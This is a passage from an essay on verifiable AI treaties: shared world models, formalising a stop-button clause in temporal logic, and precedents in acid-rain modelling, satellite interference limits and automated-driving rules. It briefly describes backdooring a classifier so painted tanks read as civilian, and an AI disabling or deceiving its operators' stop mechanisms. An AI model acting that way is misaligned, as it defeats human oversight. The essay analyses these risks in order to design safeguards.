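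In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. To either of them, a whole cake is worth 30 and half a cake 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to an equal split, although neither cares about the colour. Their expectations add up to 54, but the bet yields only 30 in total whatever the colour, while an equal split would yield 40.

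Desai and colleagues also tested a machine of this kind on a grid of squares. A confident party believed that every move would succeed, a cautious party believed that 20% would fail, and they wanted the machine to reach different squares. When every move succeeded, the machine first headed for the cautious party's square, then turned towards the confident party's after eight successes in a row. When the first move failed, the confident party's weight immediately dropped to zero, because that party had believed failure was impossible.

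Governments would have good reasons to refuse such a deal. If a state's model of next year's rainfall turned out to be worse than its neighbour's, a shared water system would start to give less weight to that state's citizens, even though they needed water just as much. A state whose model had ruled out something that then happened would permanently lose all its influence. Desai and colleagues recognise that the losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the theorem and mentions treaties as an application, likewise notes that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. It also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs at the start, which rival governments work hard to prevent.

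A treaty could let experience shift the weights on the models but keep the weights on the states' interests fixed. By the theorem, both states could then expect to do better under some other deal. That deal would be a bet between them that they can't both win, so they would probably be right to turn it down.

### Annexing a neural network

If the parties used a learned predicate to define a term such as "civilian vehicle", they would have to annex the network's parameters and specify how the system converts a camera image into numbers, how the computer rounds those numbers, and what score makes a vehicle civilian. Otherwise the definition would not be exact. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round differently, which is enough to change the result in a borderline case.

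These details are easy compared with agreeing that the network's judgements are correct. Those judgements come largely from the people who labelled its training data. Suppose 700 labellers from state A call a crowd blocking a road a protest, and 300 from state B call it a riot. A network trained on the majority label learns A's view, and nobody reading the parameters could tell that B's labellers had disagreed. The states could set quotas for labellers, but negotiating the quotas would then mean negotiating what counts as a riot, and a government could tell its labellers which label to choose.

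Networks are also easy to fool. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. They used the network's parameters to work out which way to change each pixel. A treaty annex would give everyone its network's parameters. Keeping them secret would make the attack harder, but then parliaments would be ratifying a text they couldn't read.

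The state that trains the network might also plant a backdoor in it, so that it classifies any tank with a certain pattern painted on its roof as civilian. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Joint training would reduce this risk, although a state could still hide a trigger in the data it contributes.

Small networks are safer, because existing tools can prove limits on how much their output changes when the input changes slightly. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond these tools. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that the approach needs no proofs about models of that size, because its guarantees concern the world model, which might contain small networks but nothing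 close to a modern language model. Negotiators could reasonably write that size limit into the treaty, though a small network may be too crude to recognise the concepts they care about most.

### Models that need secrets

An accurate model of a power grid shows which substations an attacker should hit, and an accurate model of a chip may reveal its maker's designs. States and companies will want to keep such details out of an annex that their rivals can read.

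Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could use one to show that its certificate is valid for a hidden model fixed in advance. But the proof would not show that the hidden model resembles the real grid, which is what the other states most need to know. Inspectors could check this only if the state let them see the data.

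A state could also reveal less and accept a stricter test. Suppose the largest power loss from a single fault is 1.3 gigawatts. The state could tell the others only that the loss is below 3 gigawatts, and the verifier would then have to assume a loss of 3. The published model would still be true, but the state would have to run a more cautious system in exchange for secrecy. The other parties would still have to trust this rough limit, but inspectors could confirm it without learning as much as they would from a full map.

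### The acid rain model

European governments have accepted a computer model as the shared basis for negotiating treaties. By the 1970s, sulphur from power stations was acidifying lakes and soils hundreds of kilometres away, often in another country. In 1985, many members of a convention on cross-border air pollution agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by a uniform 30%. The uniform cut ignored where the sulphur landed and what the cuts would cost each country, so for the next agreement negotiators wanted to compare cuts that differed by country.

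They used RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), which researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis had been building since the early 1980s. Scientific organisations from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had founded the institute near Vienna in 1972 as a bridge between the two sides of the Cold War, so neither side owned the model.

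Its core is quite simple. If country i emits Eᵢ tonnes of sulphur and a fraction tᵢⱼ of it lands in area j, the total that lands there is

Dⱼ = Σ tᵢⱼ Eᵢ + bⱼ

where the sum runs over all countries and bⱼ is sulphur from other sources. The model compares each Dⱼ with the area's critical load, an estimate of how much its ecosystems can absorb without significant damage. Given a target for each area and the cost of cuts in each country, RAINS finds the cheapest set of cuts for Europe as a whole that meets all the targets.

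Governments reported their own emissions and could correct the institute's figures for their countries. A monitoring programme under the convention calculated the transport fractions, mainly at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, and compared the predictions with measurements from stations across Europe. National centres mapped the critical loads, and a coordinating centre in the Netherlands combined the maps. A task force open to all the parties reviewed the results and compared RAINS with other models.

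The negotiators of the 1994 Oslo Protocol worked from a scenario that would close the gap between sulphur deposition and critical loads by 60%. For the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a later version of the model covered four pollutants and added ground-level ozone and excess nitrogen to the problems it assessed. Both protocols list each country's emission ceilings in an annex.

The level of acceptable damage was a political choice, not a result of RAINS. This was true of the 60% figure and of the decision to base critical loads on protecting 95% of the ecosystems in an area instead of all of them. The model's results were also not binding. Several governments accepted smaller or later cuts than the scenario called for, and Britain agreed to cut its sulphur emissions by 80% from their 1980 level, but only by 2010. The ceilings in the 1999 protocol were also weaker than those in the scenario that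 had guided the talks.

RAINS has no role in judging compliance either. A country complies if its emissions stay below its ceiling, even if RAINS was wrong about where the sulphur would land. A certificate for an AI system always depends on the agreed model of the world, much as some satellite operators already depend on agreed interference software. RAINS shows that states can share a model for bargaining, but they had less reason to dispute its errors than the parties to an AI treaty would have.

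States would also be more suspicious of each other than they were over sulphur, and errors in the model would be worse. The wind carries sulphur regardless of the model's errors, but an AI system that searches for the best plan the model allows will tend to find plans whose dangers the model underestimates, because those plans wrongly look safe.

### Can anyone build a good enough model?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody will soon build models of the world good enough for strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

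Living things are harder to model than landings. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complex. Even a perfect simulator would need data to start from. By 2024, after several years of work, a Google team had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson also expects AI to give major help with such modelling only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late.

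In a comment on Dickson's article, Martinez Suñe objects that it wrongly describes the approach as promising a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow some probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues had already given three replies to the broader complaint. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee as it should. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, someone must be able to model the world it acts in fairly accurately. Third, every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

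The reply about dangerous plans is weaker than it looks. An attacker only needs to predict what will happen along one path, and can choose a path that is easy to predict, while a guarantee has to cover every path open to the system. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no human could audit.

Ammann's better answer is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only sets a limit, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it would be enough to check each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter. This wouldn't require simulating a human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. If the model is wrong anyway, a monitor can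 compare its predictions with incoming data and switch to a simpler backup system when they diverge. The monitor helps only if the divergence shows up before the damage is done.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem into the world model, and that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that nobody had proposed to prove this. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That needs hardly any model of biology, and states have a lot of experience negotiating lists and appointing boards. The board could still make mistakes that the proof wouldn't catch.

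Ammann accepts that the approach suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the urgent dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair so soon after the paper, with many funded projects still under way.

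The complaint about shifting domains is largely right. Rival states could probably agree on a model of a DNA synthesiser, and perhaps of a power grid. But many of the dangers that might lead them to negotiate, such as an AI system that manipulates officials or helps to plan a war, depend on what particular people decide to do. A true but inexact model of those people would have to allow for almost anything, so hardly any useful system could be proved safe.

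## Drafting: from diplomatic wording to logic

Negotiators who had agreed on a world model would still have to write the clauses that the verifier checks against it. They know how to draft treaty clauses in words, but drafting in words lets them put off decisions that a formula requires. An example is the clause "The system shall not disable its operator's means of stopping it."

### The clause in words

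In an ordinary negotiation, a delegation or the chair would propose this sentence, and other delegations would add alternatives in square brackets. After a week it might look like this:

The system shall not [intentionally] [disable] [impair] its operator's means of stopping it.

Delegations then bargain over the bracketed wording, often across clauses, so one state might give up "intentionally" in return for a word it wants elsewhere. Once the brackets are gone, lawyers check that the treaty uses its terms consistently. Translators prepare the other authentic texts, the versions the parties declare legally authoritative. Treaties negotiated at the United Nations usually have six, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

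Translation can force a choice that the English text left open. "Means" can be singular or plural, but a French translator has to choose between "le moyen" and "les moyens". That choice could affect whether a system with a stop button and a remote cut-off may disable one of them. The translator can ask the negotiators, but they may not want to reopen the question, and the French text may then be more definite than what they agreed.

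### The same clause in logic

To write the clause as a formula, the parties first have to agree on its vocabulary. Suppose they recognise two means of stopping the system, a button in the control room and a cut-off line to the national regulator. They define each as working if using it would halt the system and all its copies within five seconds. These are political choices. A state that distrusts the regulator might demand a third line to an international inspectorate, and the regulator's government would probably object.

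The parties then choose a logic. Plain temporal logic cannot express how likely an event is or what would have happened otherwise. Ammann wants specifications that can express both, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The parties might instead choose a flat prohibition to avoid bargaining over an acceptable chance of failure. If they also measure time in one-minute steps, a line that fails for 30 seconds between two steps counts as working.

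When they write the formula, state A and state B produce different drafts:

A: G (button ∨ line)

B: G (button ∧ line)

As before, G stands for "at every moment", ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or". State A is satisfied if either means works, and state B wants both to work all the time. French makes the same distinction with "le moyen" and "les moyens", but the logicians must make the choice themselves rather than leave it to a translator.

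The delegations next list some cases, agree on the right answer to each where they can, and run both drafts on them.

| Case | Agreed answer | A's draft | B's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system deletes the code that reads both signals | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A storm cuts both connections | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| The system shows false readings, so nobody tries to stop it | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
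| The system switches the button off for a ten-minute test | None yet | Permitted | Forbidden |

Both drafts give the wrong result for the storm because neither includes a condition on who broke the connections. They also give the wrong result for the false readings, because the button and the line still work in that case.

Software can also search for cases that satisfy one draft and violate the other. Here it would immediately find the ten-minute test, or any other time when exactly one of the two means works. With prose, lawyers have to imagine such cases. Ammann's programme is planning a database that would show a conflict between two versions of a formal text as the constraint they violate, not just as a difference in wording, so negotiators would learn more from it than from square brackets.

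Suppose the states compromise and let the system switch off one means for testing while the other works. To deal with the storm, they define "breaks-button" as an action after which the button doesn't work one minute later, although it would have worked if the system had sent no command. "Breaks-line" is the same for the line. Sending no command is a default, so the parties have to agree on that too. Their first attempt might be

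G ¬(breaks-button ∧ breaks-line)

This forbids the system to break both at once, but it could break the button on Monday and the line on Tuesday. A better version is

G (breaks-button → X line) ∧ G (breaks-line → X button)

where X means "one step later". The system may now break either one only if the other will be working a minute later.

It could still leave the button off for good, and nobody could stop it if a storm cut the line the following week. The parties might therefore add a limit of ten minutes:

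G (breaks-button → F[0,10] button)

F[0,10] means "at some moment from now until ten minutes from now". It achieves nothing, although it looks right, because the button still works at the moment the system switches it off. The interval has to start at 1. A test case in which the button stays off all day would expose the mistake, but only if somebody thought to include one. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) discusses similar mathematical problems in European traffic regulations and notes that some of them could have gone unnoticed even if legislators had written the rules in code.

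The false readings need a separate clause, such as one requiring the operator's display to match the sensors. The system could still honestly argue that stopping it would black out a hospital. A state that fears persuasive machines may want to forbid such arguments too, and would probably need a learned predicate to define manipulation.

Diplomats can discuss hospitals and storms without reading any logic, so they can probably contribute most to the list of cases. The list would also be harder to agree on than a sentence, because each answer commits them to something.

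### How much a rule changes when people code it

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Each received the speed limits and the same record of a car's speed on an hour-long commute. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks for the task. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

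The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. One reason was that the programmers had to decide whether continuous speeding was one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a minute of speeding can mean one ticket or 60. The same question arises for the stop button if the treaty sets a penalty for each breach.

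Part of the spread must come from the different instructions, so it doesn't show how far people would diverge on the same task. All but one of the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself. A state that writes the code for a treaty might also want to add a secret exception for itself.

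Those programmers had no legal training, but people with legal training diverge too. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) had three legally trained research assistants separately code the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, any two of them shared on average about 4% of their basic terms and none of their rules. Before the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms for a new set of sections, after which they shared about 58% of their terms but only 1% of their rules.

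These figures exaggerate the disagreement because they compare wording. "If A or B, then C" means the same as "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" together, but the comparison treats them as different. After the researchers tidied up names and grammar, the proportion of shared rules rose to 17% in the first week and 39% in the second. Some real differences of interpretation remained. Three people coding different sections each week provide only weak evidence, but the result supports fixing the vocabulary before anyone writes a formula. Once two delegations share a vocabulary, software can check whether their formulas are equivalent, which is much more useful than counting matching words.

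Lawyers and programmers can also work on the code together. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for this purpose, in which the code sits next to the legal text it implements. Statutes often state a general rule and add exceptions later, and Catala lets the code follow the same order. When its developers used it to code the rules on French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

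They also showed Catala code for part of the American tax code to French lawyers, after a two-hour introduction to the language. Seven of the lawyers eventually said they could certify that the code followed the law exactly, but only two of the seven found a bug the developers had planted in it. The developers call this very encouraging, which is fair given the short training and the unfamiliar foreign law. It is worrying for a treaty, though, because five lawyers were ready to certify code with a bug in it.

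A formula also needs a fixed definition of the language it is written in. The French tax authority calculates people's taxes with a program in M, a language it designed in 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how researchers had to reverse-engineer M and define exactly what its commands meant as part of an effort to prove the program correct. A treaty would therefore have to annex the definition of its logic along with the formulas.

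### Treaty rules for roads and ships

Researchers have already put some treaty rules into temporal logic. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to keep "a sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. Maierhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, worked from this convention, German traffic law and court decisions. Leaving out the labels for the vehicles, their rule on distance is

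G ((same-lane ∧ in-front ∧ ¬O[0,t](cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in)) → safe-distance)

Here P means "one step earlier" and O[0,t] means "at some moment in the last t seconds". The inner bracket marks the moment the other car starts to cut in. The formula requires a driver to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless it cut in during the last t seconds. The convention has no such grace period, but without one a careful driver would break the rule whenever someone pulled in front of her.

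"Safe-distance" replaces "sufficient distance" with a calculation based on speeds, braking and reaction time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the driver behind takes a second to react. If both cars brake equally hard, she needs a gap of 30 metres. If hers brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the one in front at 8, she needs about 49. The diplomats who wrote "sufficient" never had to agree on any of these figures. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Negotiators could test draft rules the same way, since a rule that most careful drivers break is probably not what anyone intended.

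Krasowski and Althoff (2021) did similar work for shipping in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*. They formalised the international rules for avoiding collisions between two power-driven vessels and evaluated the result on traffic data for over 1,200 vessels in three American coastal areas. Their formulas have adjustable parameters, so numbers can replace some of the vague wording in the rules. For example, the requirement to act "in ample time" can become a number of seconds, and the requirement to turn far enough for the other ship to notice can become a number of degrees.

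The same rules require "good seamanship", which means doing what experienced sailors would do, including in situations that nobody has listed. No single parameter can replace that phrase. A formal version can include a few habits that sailors agree on, or leave the phrase out. Either way, a ship could satisfy every formula and still breach the convention. This is tolerable for ships because the convention remains in force and a court can apply the phrase after a collision.

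### Can language models do the translation?

Language models can already draft formal statements quickly, but their measured accuracy was modest in 2025. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) tested a model that translates mathematical problems into the proof language Lean. The model's first attempt matched a reference translation for 40.5% of problems in one set and 26.7% in another. The automatic matching test can reject correct translations, so the true error rates were lower, and newer models probably do better.

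People also make many mistakes in this work. *ReForm* (2025) examined formal statements written by human experts and found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of them. The terms in those mathematical statements already had exact definitions. A model that translates the phrase "its operator's means of stopping it" must also choose the definitions, and there is no reference answer to check its translation against.

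Negotiators could use these inconsistencies to find ambiguous wording. Each delegation could have its own model translate the agreed sentence several times, and software could search for cases where the translations differ. Every difference would be either a translation mistake or a question that the sentence left open, such as whether one working stop button is enough. This would be much cheaper than hiring 52 programmers. But if the models learn from similar data, they may all make the same wrong assumption, which the search would miss.

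### When the formula and the sentence disagree

The repaired formula for the stop button permits a ten-minute test. The English sentence, read literally, forbids it, because during the test the system disables one of its operator's means of stopping it. If the treaty includes both versions, which one prevails?

Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, each authentic text of a treaty in several languages has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one of them prevails. Lawyers presume that a term has the same meaning in every text. If they find a difference that ordinary interpretation can't remove, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

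The International Court of Justice used this rule in the LaGrand case. In 1999 the United States executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, despite the court's order to delay the execution. The English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which could be advice. The French text says "doivent être prises", which sounds more like a duty. In 2001 the court decided that such orders are binding, because their purpose is to stop a party from making the final judgment pointless.

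A tribunal could reconcile a formula with a sentence in the same way, but by then the verifier would already have issued or refused the certificate. It's also unclear whether a formula counts as a text in another language or only as an illustration of the English. The parties should settle both points in the treaty, and they have four main options.

| Rule in the treaty | Result for the ten-minute test | Main drawback |
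|---|---|---|
| The English prevails | Breach, despite a valid certificate | States can't rely on certificates |
| The formula prevails | No breach | Drafting errors become law |
| Neither prevails | A tribunal decides, given the treaty's purpose | The decision may come too late |
| Both must permit the action | Breach | Some useful actions stop until the parties repair the text |

The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network, is an example of what can happen under the second option. In 2016 someone used a flaw in the program to take a large part of the fund's money. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) points out that if code is law, such a flaw is a feature and not an error. Most of the network refused to accept that and rewrote its records to return the money. States would probably react the same way to a bad enough mistake, whatever the treaty said about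 the formula.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) adds that if the algorithm is the law, nobody can argue that an official has misapplied it, only that the law itself is wrong. This would remove many disputes over interpretation, but also the usual way of dealing with unforeseen cases.

A formula can also replace a treaty's wording in practice, even if no one has formally given it priority. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must cross to count as a strike, by reference to the batter's body. Major League Baseball's automated system instead uses fixed percentages of the batter's height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes this kind of gap between a clear rule and its enforcement as deliberate, and notes that the algorithm's call is final. The same could happen with a treaty if governments got used to treating a certificate as proof of compliance.

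The parties could also divide the rules between the two versions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, would apply coded rules wherever they exist and refer to the rest of the law, including court decisions, in the ordinary way. It cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code. The division works if each rule clearly belongs in one version, but the stop-button clause belongs in both.

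For that clause, the fourth option seems best. If the versions conflict, the system has to postpone a test, which is a minor harm compared with losing the ability to stop the system. The argument is weaker for a system that runs a power grid, where waiting can also do harm. The parties could reduce conflicts by annexing their list of agreed cases and giving it priority over both the sentence and the formula. Listing the ten-minute test as permitted, for example, would remove the conflict over it. Diplomats can read such a list and software can check it, but it settles only the cases it includes.

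### Who can take part

Few foreign ministries employ logicians, and a government that can't read a formula won't know what it is signing. It could hire a firm to write and check its proposals, but Robohub reports that Shay and colleagues warned against outsourcing the coding of law, because seemingly minor details can require decisions by someone with the authority to make rules. For example, a contractor who chose "or" instead of "and" in the stop-button clause would have decided a question that states A and B were still negotiating.

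Witt and colleagues recommend teams that combine programming with knowledge of the subject and of legal interpretation. A small administration can do some of this. In Jersey, an island of about 100,000 people, the legislative drafting office has a project to mark the if-then structure of draft provisions so that machines can read it. Waddington (2023), in *Jersey's project on parsing drafts for if-then structures for "Rules as Code"*, describes how legislative drafters can do this themselves. This marking falls far short of writing temporal logic, but it would help a delegation notice a missing condition.

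Poorer states could also share a team of experts or rely on a neutral institute, as European governments did with the acid rain model. Language models could explain a formula in words, but a delegation would be unwise to trust only a model built by a rival. A public program might help more by letting any delegation enter a case, such as a storm or a ten-minute test, and see what each draft permits.

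States that miss the drafting will have little chance to influence the text later. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) summarises the legal scholar Laurence Diver's view that people have to establish the legitimacy of coded rules at the design stage, because they have little room to reinterpret code afterwards. A state without logicians may therefore have good reason to insist that the English text prevails over the formal one, even if this makes every certificate less reliable.

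## Two regimes that already test compliance by formula

States have already agreed to test compliance by formula in two fields, satellite interference and automated driving. The satellite rules limit how much power a constellation in low orbit may direct at the stations of older networks. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, uses software to check whether constellations meet these limits. The driving rules use an inequality to determine which collisions a self-driving car must avoid. Both sets of rules have been in force for years, so there is some record of how well the formulas have worked.

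### Power limits for satellites

A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator and keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so a dish on the ground can point at it permanently. Low-orbit satellites, such as SpaceX's Starlink, cross the sky in minutes. If one crosses the line between a dish and its geostationary satellite while transmitting on the same frequency, the dish picks up both signals, and the low satellite may be sixty times closer.

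The Radio Regulations, the ITU's treaty on radio frequencies, limit this interference through a quantity called equivalent power flux density (EPFD). The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), an order of the American communications regulator, defines it as the total power that a constellation produces at a receiving station, taking the station's antenna into account. In simplified form:

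EPFD = Σ (pᵢ / 4πdᵢ²) × (gᵢ / gₘₐₓ)

In the sum over the satellites in the constellation, pᵢ measures how strongly satellite i transmits towards the dish, dᵢ is its distance from the dish, and gᵢ / gₘₐₓ is the dish's sensitivity in that direction compared with straight ahead. A satellite straight ahead therefore counts in full. If the dish is 10,000 times less sensitive to signals from one side, 10,000 similar satellites on that side add as much as one straight ahead.

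EPFD changes from second to second, so the limits form a curve. A constellation may exceed a low level for some percentage of the time and a higher level for a smaller percentage, but it may never exceed the highest level. Operators comply mainly by switching satellites off when they come too close to the line between a dish and the satellite it points at, and by limiting how many satellites serve the same place at once.

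### How the software checks a constellation

A government that wants to register a constellation sends a technical description to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which runs software that follows Recommendation ITU-R S.1503. The software first searches for the combination of dish location and geostationary satellite at which the constellation would produce the highest EPFD. It places an imaginary dish there, moves the satellites along their orbits in small time steps, and calculates the EPFD at each step. Finally, it compares the share of time the EPFD exceeds each level with the limits. According to *Resolution 770 After WRC 23*, a note by the software company Transfinite, a filing within the limits gets a favourable finding and any other gets an unfavourable one.

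A simulation can miss an alignment if its time step is too long. Seen from directly below, a satellite 550 km up moves about 0.8 degrees per second, so it crosses a beam 1.5 degrees wide in about two seconds. A simulation with ten-second steps could miss that crossing. The current version of the recommendation, ITU (2023), therefore has a section on calculating the step.

This is probably the closest existing match for the three parts of guaranteed safe AI. The orbits and antenna patterns are the world model, the EPFD curve is the specification, and the Bureau's software is the verifier. The favourable finding works as a certificate, although it is based on a simulation rather than a proof.

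The recommendation describes what the software must do, so anyone can write a version. An earlier edition, ITU (2005), included procedures for evaluating candidate programs. Transfinite's *Visualyse EPFD User Guide* reports that another firm, Agenium, independently wrote a second version because the algorithm is complex, and that the two versions were then compared. An AI treaty could copy this practice, which would expose programming mistakes but not mistakes in the description that both programs follow.

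States adopted the present limits in 2000, but the Bureau had no usable software to verify compliance until about 2016. In the meantime it issued "qualified favourable" findings to governments that promised to comply. States could also sign an AI specification before anyone had built a verifier for it, but they would then have only promises of compliance to rely on.

The finding also applies only to the constellation described in the filing. The operator supplies the figures for how strongly its satellites transmit and how many of them serve one place, and the software uses these figures without checking them. The Radio Regulations contain separate operational limits that relate to measurements of real signals, but Transfinite's program does not cover them.

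### Who set the limits, and what they missed

Low-orbit satellites had long had a duty not to cause "unacceptable interference" to geostationary ones, a standard rather than a rule. According to Payload's *LEO and GEO Satellite Operators Battle It Out on EPFD Rules*, low-orbit companies struggled to reach agreement with every existing geostationary operator, and a low-orbit system with priority could have blocked later geostationary ones. When companies proposed large constellations in the 1990s, governments decided to set a numerical limit on acceptable interference.

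They did so at World Radiocommunication Conferences, where the ITU's member states revise the Radio Regulations every few years. The 1997 conference adopted provisional limits (ITU 2000), and the 2000 conference settled them. Engineers tested possible limits on the combined interference from all constellations against a set of reference links until they had a curve that protected every link and that all sides accepted. They then converted it into a limit for each constellation, assuming that the equivalent of 3.5 constellations would share the sky.

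A constellation that meets the limits counts as having met the older duty. In the terms of the stop-button example, the formula prevails over the sentence. This gives operators the certainty they wanted, but a geostationary operator that still suffers interference can't appeal to the duty.

The limit for each constellation leaves a gap because the Bureau examines one filing at a time. An operator could in principle file one constellation as two and receive a full allowance for each, much as a developer could split work among a hundred AI systems with separate risk budgets. Limits on combined interference still apply, but checking one filing can't show whether the total exceeds them.

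The worst-case search may leave another gap because it targets the highest peak of interference, while the limits also restrict how often lower levels occur. The chosen location therefore needn't be the worst on every part of the curve, and an operator that knows the algorithm could design its system to meet the limits at the location it expects the software to select.

Some provisions are less rigid. For certain very sensitive dishes, Transfinite lists additional EPFD values that only trigger an obligation to coordinate. In one frequency band, the trigger for satellites up to 2,500 km high is about 3.5 billionths of a billionth of a watt per square metre in each 40 kHz of spectrum. For higher satellites, it is more than 500 times lower. An AI treaty could likewise set some thresholds that start a consultation instead of a shutdown.

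### The fight over revising them

The limits set in 2000 relied on theoretical designs for constellations, many of which were never built. SpaceX and Amazon now argue that the limits protect geostationary satellites far more than necessary. SpaceX's spectrum lead at the ITU called the limits "spectrally inefficient", according to Runway Girl Network. Established geostationary operators worry about interference with services they already sell.

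An inter-American proposal to the 2023 conference, signed by ten states including the United States, would have put a review of the limits on the agenda for 2027. SpaceNews called the issue one of the conference's most divisive. The proposal failed, but the conference invited technical studies of the limits "without any regulatory consequences". Some delegates thought this ruled out any proposal to change the limits before 2031, while SpaceX and a lobby group created by Amazon disagreed. The governments couldn't agree on a number, so they used constructive ambiguity to settle when they would next discuss it.

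*WRC-27*, by SES, one of the largest geostationary operators, reports that the ITU group began its studies by trying to understand the assumptions, methods and parameters behind the 2000 limits. A formula records exactly what negotiators agreed on but not why, so an AI treaty that annexes a formula should also annex the calculations that produced it. Otherwise, the parties may later be unable to tell which constants still make sense.

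The United States went ahead alone. After SatNews' *SpaceX and GSO Giants Clash Over FCC Spectrum Sharing Rules* (2026) reported sharp exchanges between SpaceX and the geostationary operators SES and Viasat in March, the FCC replaced the EPFD limits for American service on 30 April. Operators must now try to agree among themselves on how much interference is tolerable. If they fail, four backstops apply:

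- Average data throughput on a geostationary link that adapts to interference may fall by at most 3%.
- The link may be unavailable for at most an extra 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.
- For links that cannot adapt, interference must stay below about 9% of the background noise for 80% of the time.
- Low-orbit satellites must keep at least 3 degrees away from the geostationary arc, as seen from the ground.

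The first two measure the loss of service, for which received power was only a proxy. States had already moved in this direction for some higher frequencies in 2019. The FCC also objected that the old limits applied whatever the companies agreed, even if a geostationary operator would have accepted more interference in return for payment.

The order cites possible capacity gains of 100% to 700%, but those figures come from SpaceX and Amazon. It also sets no limit on the combined interference from several constellations, which seems risky if more large ones are coming.

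The American change does not breach the treaty as long as it affects only American territory, because the Radio Regulations let a constellation exceed the limits over any country whose government agrees. The limits still apply elsewhere. In June, de Selding (2026) reported that European officials had left little hope of a decision at next year's conference in Shanghai. A change in 2031 would come 31 years after states set the limits.

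Positions may shift before then for commercial reasons. Alta Grove's *Argentina's regulator, Amazon Leo and the FCC on easing restrictions* notes that SES has merged with Intelsat, which had not opposed the studies, and now sells a combined service with Starlink. A company that profits from both kinds of satellite has less reason to defend a strict limit, but rival armies can't combine their interests through a merger.

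### When a car must avoid a collision

The second formula appears in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems that drive a car on a motorway without the driver's constant supervision. Governments negotiated it in a forum hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* (2020). The original text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

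On such a road, one of the worst dangers is a slower vehicle that suddenly cuts in. The regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed, and TTC (time to collision) is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. If the self-driving car is 10 m/s faster, the right-hand side is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, so the car must avoid the collision if the other vehicle cuts in more than about 11.8 metres ahead.

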